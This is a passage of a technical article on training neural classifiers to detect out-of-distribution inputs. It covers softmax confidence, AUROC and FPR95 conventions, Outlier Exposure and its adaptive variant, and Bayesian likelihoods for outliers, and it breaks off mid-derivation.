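# Training neural classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs

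## The detection problem and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier of food photographs will eventually receive a selfie, and it will label the selfie as a dish unless its builders have provided for such inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey, gives this example and dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. It also gives a more serious example, in which a self-driving car encounters an object absent from its training data and should hand control to the driver.

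Some methods detect out-of-distribution inputs by computing a signal from an existing classifier, while others change how the classifier is trained to strengthen that signal. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these training-agnostic and training-driven methods, and divide the literature accordingly.

### Softmax and the unknown input

A neural classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

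$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, gives a picture logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates these to about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum to get probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the picture shows a teapot, the probabilities for cat, dog and horse must still add up to 100%, because there is no other class. Three nearly equal logits would at least indicate uncertainty, but ordinary training includes no teapots, so it doesn't teach the network to produce such logits for them.

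Softmax also discards information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 93.6% for cat, although the evidence for every class is now much weaker. The exponential also grows so fast that small differences in logits become large differences in probability. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability to 99.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of the misplaced confidence they measured to this growth. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. Networks built from the common ReLU unit can provably approach 100% confidence on inputs far from the data.

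### What counts as an outlier

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training data. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution, or an outlier. This definition is too broad to be useful on its own, because a distribution over inputs and labels can change in more than one way.

Under semantic shift, the input falls outside the known classes, as when a classifier of animals is given a photograph of a car. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives a text example, in which a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known classes still apply. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. Similarly, a model trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews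 can usually do the same for book reviews, which use much the same words of praise but say "book" instead of "movie".

Most researchers want detectors to flag only semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that the classifier should be able to handle inputs with covariate shift, so these count as in-distribution. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, for instance in medical imaging, where a hospital may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training scans.

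Outliers also differ in how close they are to the training data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives a wolf as an example of a near outlier for a classifier that recognises dogs. A photograph of a house number is a far outlier for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For text, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues collected requests to a dialogue system under 150 intents, along with requests that fit none of them, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) trained on half of the banking intents from that dataset and used the other half as near outliers. For far outliers, it paired whole datasets, such as newsgroup posts as the familiar data and sentences from film reviews as the outliers.

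Researchers have not agreed on how to separate near outliers from far ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, called datasets "near" if they had only semantic shift and "far" if they also had an obvious covariate shift. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) sorts text outliers into four grades, from unseen intents in a familiar category to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets for CIFAR-10 by content. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K were too varied for that, so they sorted its outlier sets by how poorly existing detectors performed, which makes near outliers harder by definition.

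*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a marked shift in definitions and benchmarks since the arrival of large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. The user can give such a model the classes as a list of names, and an outlier is then any picture that belongs to none of those classes, even if similar pictures were in the pretraining data.

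### A score, a threshold and ten inputs

A detector consists of a detection score S(x) and a threshold δ. It accepts the input if S(x) ≥ δ and flags it otherwise. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means an anomaly.) The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

The cat picture above scores 0.936. MSP needs no retraining and almost no extra computation, and newer methods still measure themselves against it.

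Any threshold trades missed outliers against false alarms on familiar inputs. Suppose a ten-class network produces these MSP values for five in-distribution inputs and five outliers:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Outlier | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The usual summary across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. Its area equals the probability that a random outlier looks more anomalous than a random in-distribution input, so it is easy to compute by hand for the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here. The in-distribution inputs with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.97 score above all five outliers, those at 0.92 and 0.85 above four each, and the one at 0.60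 above three. That puts 21 of the 25 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% by chance. Three of the four misordered pairs involve the outlier with an MSP of 0.95.

The other common measure, FPR95, is the fraction of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. It then also accepts two of the five outliers, those at 0.95 and 0.70, so the false positive rate is 40%.

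Neither figure depends on how common outliers are, although in use this strongly affects how many alarms are correct. Given 10,000 inputs of which 100 are outliers, a detector with the same FPR95 of 40% would flag 60 of the outliers along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of outliers.

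MSP can achieve a high AUROC even when confidence is inflated, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Real digits scored even higher than the noise images that drew 91% confidence from the digit classifier, so Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 90%. The AUROC was 95% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of scenes as outliers, and 75% for a text classifier trained on fifteen newsgroups and tested on posts from five others.

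Detection results also depend on the kind of shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* took a classifier trained on film reviews and tested it on reviews of businesses, a covariate shift. MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 57.5%, barely above chance, while a language model's estimate of how predictable the text was reached 98.7%. MSP's score is hard to call a failure, because the classifier labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews, so lower confidence wasn't warranted. When the outliers were news stories from unseen categories, MSP did better, with 78.9% against 60.2% for the language model. MSP is therefore at least sensitive to new categories, which the classifier can't label correctly, though it is far from perfect at detecting them.

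### The two conventions for FPR95

The false positive rate depends on which class is called positive, and researchers have never settled on a convention. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, as in the calculation above. The paper reports the complement of the false positive rate, which is the share of outliers rejected at the same threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network tested on photographs of scenes, that share was 14.0%, equivalent to an FPR95 of 86.0%.

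*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. In the ten-input example, the detector must flag all five outliers to meet that target. The highest-scoring outlier is at 0.95, so the detector flags every input at or below that score, including the familiar ones at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. The FPR95 is therefore 3/5, or 60%, compared with 40% from the same scores under the other convention. The AUROC is 84% under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

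Two conventions for FPR95 remain in use. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive. Neither version can be converted into the other without the underlying scores, and papers don't always state which one they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists several that cite one another but switch conventions without saying so. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) avoids the ambiguity by calling the false-alarm version FNR@95.

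The FPR95 of Lee and colleagues is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. An operator can set that threshold using familiar inputs alone. The version of Hendrycks and colleagues is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers, so setting it requires a sample of the outliers one hopes to catch. Below, FPR95 means the share of outliers accepted, except where a source reverses the roles.

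### Why change the training

A post-hoc method applies a detection score to a trained classifier. It does not change the classifier's accuracy, and it avoids the cost of retraining, which Yang and colleagues note can be prohibitive in production. Some post-hoc methods do more than take the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input to widen the gap in softmax scores between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

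A detection score can separate two inputs only if the network responds to them differently. If a network tells dogs from cats mainly by snout length, a fox may produce the same logits as a dog, and any score computed from the logits alone will then be the same for both. Scores that use the network's internal features have more information, but those features also come from training to tell the known classes apart, and that task does not require the network to keep the details that distinguish a fox. Lee and colleagues cited this dependence on the classifier as their reason for changing the training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and argues that detection from a supervised classifier's features or logits has errors that no choice of score can remove.

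Post-hoc scores therefore have a ceiling, but that doesn't mean retraining beats them in practice. In the 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which approach did better changed with scale. On CIFAR-10, the best post-hoc score reached an AUROC of 90.6% on near outliers, against 92.7% for the best method that changed the training without using outliers. On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc score led by 78.2% to 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues left methods that train on outliers out of the ImageNet-1K test because they found it hard to assemble training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

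Most of the training methods fit one template. They keep the ordinary classification loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, and add a second term Ω with a weight λ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \; + \; \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ for the labelled training distribution. In some methods Ω is an average loss over training outliers, for example a penalty for confident predictions on them; in others it uses no outliers and constrains the network's outputs on the labelled data. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large λ makes the added term outweigh the classification loss and reduces accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. The formula does not specify what Ω should penalise, whether any outliers it needs come from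 real data or a generator, how large λ should be, or which detection score to use with the finished network.

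## Training for uniform predictions on outliers

When a classifier of cats, dogs and horses is shown a picture of a teapot, its most cautious output is a probability of one third for each class, which also gives the lowest possible MSP. This suggests a simple choice for the added term Ω, which is to penalise the network whenever its predictions on a collected set of outliers depart from the uniform distribution, where each of the K classes has a probability of 1/K.

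### The confidence loss

Lee and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2017, in what they called the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \; + \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the source of the training outliers, U is the uniform distribution, and β is the weight written as λ in the general template. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. With U as the first distribution it works out to

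$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;-\; \log K$$

In Outlier Exposure (OE), published a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction instead:

$$H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) + \log K$$

The two penalties differ only by log K, a constant equal to 2.30 for ten classes. This constant affects neither the gradient nor the location of the minimum, so the two losses are interchangeable if the outliers and the weight are the same. The papers differ mainly in where their outliers come from. Lee and colleagues went on to generate theirs with an adversarial network, while Hendrycks and colleagues used large existing collections of images and text.

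Lee and colleagues first tested the loss with real outliers, and the results depended on which dataset supplied them. They trained a classifier on house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of house numbers, it rejected 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 47.4% with ordinary training, and nearly all images from three sources it had not trained on. When they swapped the two datasets, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 99.8% of house numbers, but its rejection rate for photographs of scenes fell from 14.0% with ordinary training to 10.5%. The tuning also favored good results, since they chose β, the learning rate and the batch size using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset.

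### One outlier, one step

Suppose a picture of a teapot gets the same logits as the cat picture in the earlier example, 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities are again about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and their negative logarithms are 0.07, 3.07 and 4.07. The OE penalty is their average, 2.40. It reaches its minimum of log 3, or 1.10, when the three probabilities are equal.

To see how training lowers the penalty, it helps to rewrite it in terms of the logits. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$,

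$$H(U;p) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

The gradient for each logit is therefore the class's probability minus 1/K. For the teapot this is +0.603 for cat, −0.287 for dog and −0.316 for horse. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits changes them to about 3.40, 1.29 and 0.32. The probability of cat falls from 93.6% to 85.7%, and the penalty falls from 2.40 to 1.89. The three gradients sum to zero, so the step brings the logits closer together but leaves their average at 1.67. Logits of 10, 10 and 10 would minimize the penalty just as well as three zeros.

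A cat image with the same logits has a gradient of −0.064 on the cat logit, because its classification loss is already low. The teapot's gradient is more than nine times as large in magnitude, or nearly five times with λ = 0.5. A confident prediction on an outlier therefore produces a large gradient, which shrinks as the probabilities become more uniform.

A training step on the teapot changes its logits by adjusting weights that the network also uses for other inputs. The step can therefore reduce confidence on a kettle the network has never seen, which is the purpose of the method, but also on a real cat whose features overlap with the teapot's.

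### The prediction that minimises the loss

Repeated steps on familiar inputs and outliers pull the network in two directions wherever the two kinds of input overlap. For a sufficiently flexible network, the point of balance is easy to derive. At a given input x, let $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$ be the densities of familiar data and training outliers, and let $\pi_k(x)$ be the true probability of class k if x is familiar. If the network predicts $q_k$, the contribution of x to the total loss is

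$$-\,p_{\mathrm{in}}\sum_{k}\pi_k\log q_k \;-\; \lambda\,p_{\mathrm{out}}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{K}\log q_k \;=\; -\sum_{k} w_k\log q_k, \qquad w_k = p_{\mathrm{in}}\,\pi_k + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{out}}}{K}$$

A sum of this form is smallest, among probabilities that add up to 1, when each $q_k$ is proportional to its weight $w_k$. (Setting the derivative of $-\sum_k w_k\log q_k + \mu(\sum_k q_k - 1)$ to zero gives $q_k = w_k/\mu$.) The weights add up to $p_{\mathrm{in}} + \lambda p_{\mathrm{out}}$, so

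$$q_k(x) = r\,\pi_k(x) + \frac{1-r}{K}, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}$$

The best prediction is a mixture of the true class probabilities, with weight r, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − r. The value of r ranges from 1 where training outliers never occur to 0 where only outliers occur. Between these extremes, a larger weight λ lowers r. For example, if the in-distribution and outlier densities are equal, r is 2/3 with λ = 0.5 and 1/2 with λ = 1.

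The mixture adds the same amount to every class, so the most likely class stays the most likely for any r above zero. In principle, then, the penalty does not reduce accuracy, and any loss in practice comes from the limits of real networks and training. Where neither familiar data nor training outliers occur, both densities are zero and the loss does not determine the prediction. Whether the network detects a kind of outlier it was not trained on therefore depends on how it extrapolates.

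MSP measures two things at once under this formula. At the optimum,

$$\max_k q_k = \frac{1}{K} + r\Big(\max_k \pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

so it falls either when r is low or when the familiar classes are hard to tell apart. Imagine a photograph of a plush toy cat. If it counts as familiar it is certainly a cat, but after weighting by λ such pictures are as common among the outliers as in the labelled data, so r is 1/2. The best prediction is 2/3 for cat and 1/6 for each of the others. Now take a photograph that shows only a tail, of a sort that never occurs among the outliers, and suppose two such tails in three belong to cats and the third to a dog. Here r is 1, the best prediction is 2/3 cat and 1/3 dog, and the MSP is again 2/3. No threshold on MSP can flag the toy and accept the tail.

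A score that uses all three probabilities could still separate these two pictures, because the probability of horse is zero for the tail and 1/6 for the toy. But if the remaining third of tails were split equally between dogs and horses, both pictures would have the same three probabilities, and no score based on those probabilities could separate them.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) derived the same optimum in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* and concluded that MSP and r rank inputs differently. If test outliers came from the same source as the training outliers, r would be the ideal score and MSP's dependence on class ambiguity would be an error. Test outliers usually come from elsewhere, so this dependence is less obviously harmful. Bitterwolf and colleagues also caution that these results describe an ideal limit, which a trained network may approach arbitrarily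 slowly.

### The Outlier Exposure study

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary trained classifiers with the uniform penalty, using λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They fine-tuned most image classifiers for 10 epochs (passes through the labelled training set), a scene classifier (Places365) for 5, and the text classifiers, which were small recurrent networks, for 2.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures that its creators have since withdrawn. Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) and Places365 required sharper pictures, so their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories. For text, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. To keep the training outliers separate from the test outliers, the researchers removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny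 Images and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K.

They chose λ using artificial validation outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned their method on the outliers they tested. The artificial outliers included uniform noise and in-distribution images that were blended in pairs, cut into pieces and rearranged, or inverted in colour. They then tested one fine-tuned network per task on all of that task's eight to ten test sets.

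The results below are averages over those test sets, with MSP as the score. They use the reversed convention, so the false positives are *familiar* inputs. The threshold is set to detect 95% of outliers, or 90% for the three text datasets.

| Familiar data | Task | False positive rate, before → after OE | AUROC, before → after OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | 6.3% → 0.1% | 98.0% → 100.0% |
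| CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of object | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | a hundred kinds of object | 62.7% → 38.5% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 kinds of object | 66.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 63.5% → 28.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | topics | 42.4% → 4.9% | 82.7% → 97.7% |
| TREC | types of question | 43.5% → 0.8% | 82.1% → 99.3% |
| SST | sentiment of film reviews | 74.9% → 27.3% | 61.6% → 89.3% |

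These are large improvements, but the averages include easy cases. Three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier are artificial (two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-generated blobs). On the other five, which contain real images, the average for CIFAR-100 falls from 70.0% to 53.3%, a smaller improvement than the one in the table. The improvement for CIFAR-10 shrinks less, with the average falling from 40.3% to 14.9%.

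OE had almost no effect on some near outliers. When CIFAR-10 images served as outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, the false positive rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For scenes from 69 categories missing from Places365, it rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. A plausible explanation is that the training outliers are rare near these images. In that case, r in the optimum derived above is close to 1 there, and the loss barely changes the network's confidence.

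For networks trained this way, Hendrycks and colleagues got better results than with MSP by scoring each input with the training penalty itself. This is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, and a low value indicates an outlier. Unlike MSP, this score depends on how the network distributes the small probabilities, and the benefit was greatest with many classes. For Tiny ImageNet, the average false positive rate fell from 14.0% to 7.5%, and the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. For CIFAR-10, the average false positive rate fell only from 9.5% to 9.0%.

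Fine-tuning was a compromise to save time and memory. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start had a false positive rate of 6.15%, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning.

The study also applied OE to models other than classifiers. The general objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OE}}(f(x'),f(x),y)\big]\Big]$$

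where f is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is its original loss, and the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OE}}$ depends on the detector. For a language model that predicts the next word, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform penalty and spread it over the whole vocabulary. The AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the likelihood of an image, has no classes to spread probability over. They gave it a margin loss instead, which falls to zero once an outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds a familiar image's by at least the number of pixels. After training on CIFAR-10, the original model had assigned *higher* likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, for an AUROC of 15.8%. The margin loss raised this to 75.8%.

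All these results are from 2018 and are for small networks, but the classifier penalty is still used unchanged. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), for example, applies it to classifiers of plant disease. *AOE* (2026) reran OE on a larger problem and found less benefit. The familiar data were 200 classes of ImageNet, and the training outliers were the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. On near outliers, FPR95, measured as the share of outliers accepted, fell only from 54.8% with the MSP of an ordinary network to 52.6% with OE. On far outliers, FPR95 barely changed, and the AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%.

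### The case against uniform labels

*AOE* (May 2026) attributes part of the problem to the uniform target. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a frog, and a label that gives trucks and frogs equal probability discards this resemblance. The paper calls this effect over-softening and proposes a replacement, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE). Botschen (2025) had already used the same abbreviation for a different method in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*.

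AOE replaces the uniform label with a softened copy of the network's own prediction:

$$q_T(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big), \qquad T > 1$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature T brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. With T = 2, the teapot's prediction of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 softens to a target of 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. T is learned along with the network and kept between 1 and 10. In the joint version, one loss pulls the softened prediction towards the uniform distribution and the ordinary prediction towards the softened one. The alternating version first adjusts T to bring the softened prediction closer to uniform, then trains the network with T fixed.

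The theoretical case begins with a correct observation. Under the uniform penalty, a gradient step of size η shrinks the gap between any two logits $z_i > z_j$ by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$. Whether this does any harm is another matter. The paper's main theorem concerns the separation Δ, which is the average MSP of familiar inputs minus that of outliers. Write μ for the average gap between the two largest logits, and v² for the variance of that gap. The theorem then gives the upper bound

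$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\mathrm{in}}}} - \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_{\mathrm{out}}}} - \frac{(K-1)e^{-\mu_{\mathrm{out}}}}{2\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_{\mathrm{out}}}\big)^2}\,v_{\mathrm{out}}^2 + R$$

where R collects approximation errors. *AOE* reads this as a sign that uniform labels limit the separation, but the bound points the other way. Leaving R aside, it is highest when $\mu_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{out}}^2$ are both zero, which is what a uniform prediction on every outlier achieves. With ten classes, the second term is then 0.10; at an average gap of 2 it grows to 0.45, and the bound drops accordingly. This agrees with common sense, since MSP can't fall below 1/K and a uniform prediction reaches that minimum. The proof has a weakness of its own too. At one step it needs a lower bound but substitutes a larger quantity, and it moves the discrepancy into R without limiting R's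 size.

Training on uniform labels could still reduce the separation indirectly, by lowering confidence on familiar inputs or by generalising badly to new outliers. Both effects are plausible because the network uses the same weights for all inputs. The theorem covers neither, because it takes $\mu_{\mathrm{in}}$ as given and does not distinguish between training and test outliers.

A second theorem shows that softened labels shrink the logit gaps more slowly. For example, with the target held fixed, the gradient on the teapot's cat logit is 0.20 with T = 2, compared with 0.60 for a uniform label. But the target flattens along with the prediction, and for any T above 1 the two match only when all logits are equal. AOE and OE therefore both lead to uniform predictions on inputs that occur only as outliers.

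They differ where outliers and familiar data overlap. Replacing 1/K with $q_T$ in the earlier derivation changes the balance to

$$q_k = r\,\pi_k + (1-r)\,q_{T,k}$$

For the plush cat, with r = 1/2 and T = 2, the probability of cat settles at about 0.79 instead of 0.67. Plain OE would produce the same prediction if λ were cut by slightly more than half, so AOE acts like a weaker uniform penalty at such inputs. This could well help if λ was too large, but the improvement would not show that uniform is the wrong target.

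A third theorem states that the best temperature is finite, because a softened label is closer than a uniform one to the outlier's "true" relation to the classes. The proof defines that relation as the network's own prediction plus a little random noise. A mildly softened prediction is closer to the original prediction than a uniform distribution is, whether or not the prediction was sensible. By this standard, the best label would be the prediction with almost no softening, and the network would learn nothing from it.

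In the experiments AOE does beat plain OE, mostly by small margins. These are the FPR95 figures for the joint version, again as shares of outliers accepted:

| Familiar data | Near outliers, OE → AOE | Far outliers, OE → AOE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% → 17.4% | 13.1% → 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% → 30.1% | 54.8% → 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% → 50.8% | 35.2% → 33.1% |

The largest gain, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, comes mainly from the house-number test set, where the share of images accepted fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. The other three test sets improved by two to four points each. The gain also depends on the network, and is 8.7 points with the ResNet-18 in the table but 1.3 points with a WideResNet.

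The near average for CIFAR-100 combines results that are even further apart. With plain OE, the network accepted 61.3% of CIFAR-10 images but only 0.2% of Tiny ImageNet images. The training outliers also came from Tiny ImageNet, though from different categories. AOE barely changed either figure.

One of the paper's ablations helps test the claim about resemblance, because it gave the training outliers random class labels, which contain no information about what an outlier looks like. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, this lowered the acceptance rate from 54.8% to 51.2%, about two-fifths of AOE's gain. If each class is equally likely to be drawn, the average gradient from random labels is $p_k - 1/K$, the same as for the uniform label, so that part of the gain must come from noise in training or variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, random labels did slightly worse than uniform ones while AOE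 did better, so AOE may offer something beyond noise. A useful control would be plain OE with a smaller λ, or with the gradually rising weight that worked best for AOE, but the ablation on the weight covers only AOE.

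## Outliers as terms in a likelihood

OE and its variants add a penalty to the training loss, and the researcher chooses its coefficient λ. This works for ordinary training, which produces a single set of network weights. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, so an outlier term should be the probability of some observation given the weights.

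### Why Bayesian inference needs a likelihood

Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(θ), which describes how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability that the weights give to the training labels, yields the posterior, up to a constant:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_i p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

To classify a new input, the network averages the predictions of many weight settings drawn from the posterior. Practitioners cannot compute the exact posterior of a large network, so they approximate it. The Laplace approximation trains a network in the ordinary way, then centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where the loss changes little. Variational Bayes searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

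Ordinary training finds only the peak of the posterior, with weight decay acting as a Gaussian prior. Multiplying the whole objective by ten doesn't move the peak, but it divides the variance of the Laplace approximation by ten, as if there were ten times as much evidence. The posterior therefore depends on the scale of each term, and a penalty with a hand-tuned weight has no natural scale.

Weights that the data leave undetermined should disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so averaging over them should lower a Bayesian network's confidence. Yet Bayesian networks detected outliers less well than OE. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) suspected that the training data explained the gap, since OE trains on outliers and Bayesian networks had no clear way to do so.

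One way around the problem is to put the penalty in the prior, multiplying p(θ) by $e^{-\lambda\Omega(\theta)}$. For a fixed λ, the posterior is the same whether the penalty is in the prior or the likelihood, because it depends only on their product. Kristiadi and colleagues reject the idea in a footnote for two reasons. First, the prior would depend on a collection of images, which is controversial because a prior is meant to be chosen before seeing the data. Second, variational Bayes needs the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its approximation and the prior, which has a simple formula when both are Gaussian, but not when the prior contains the network's outputs on thousands of images.

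The second obstacle can mostly be overcome, because the extra factor separates from the divergence as an average of λΩ over sampled weights, which the algorithm can estimate the same way it estimates the likelihood. This leaves a normalising constant that depends on λ. The constant can be ignored while λ is fixed, but choosing λ by how well the model explains the data requires computing it. The main drawback is that the outlier term becomes harder to interpret, since such a prior does not determine how much evidence an outlier provides.

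### Four ways to label an outlier

A likelihood for outliers requires a label for each one. Kristiadi and colleagues tried four constructions, which they ordered from most principled to most heuristic.

The first adds a none class. The network gets an extra output, K + 1, and every training outlier gets that label. The ordinary classification likelihood then covers all the data:

$$\log p(D, D_{\mathrm{out}}\mid\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_y(x) + \sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{out}}}\log p_{K+1}(x)$$

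This assumes that "none of these" is a class like any other, and that the probabilities of all K + 1 labels add up to 1. The none class also removes an ambiguity of the uniform penalty, under which the plush cat and the photograph of a tail in the earlier example both had an MSP of 2/3. With a none class, the best prediction for the plush cat is 1/2 cat and 1/2 none, while the best prediction for the tail is still 2/3 cat and 1/3 dog, with a probability of 0 for none.

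Soft labels keep the K original classes but let a label be any probability vector. A cat gets (1, 0, 0), and an outlier gets the uniform vector u = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The likelihood must then be a distribution over probability vectors, for which the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\log \mathrm{Dir}(y;\alpha) = \log\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Gamma(\alpha_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k-1)\log y_k, \qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

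Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula as printed in the paper lacks the sum over the log Γ(α_k) terms. Kristiadi and colleagues set $\alpha_k = \gamma\,p_k(x)$, so the softmax output gives the centre of the distribution and a fixed number γ, the precision, determines how tightly labels cluster around it.

Substituting the uniform label, and using $\log\Gamma(\alpha)=\log\Gamma(1+\alpha)-\log\alpha$, shows what this does to an outlier:

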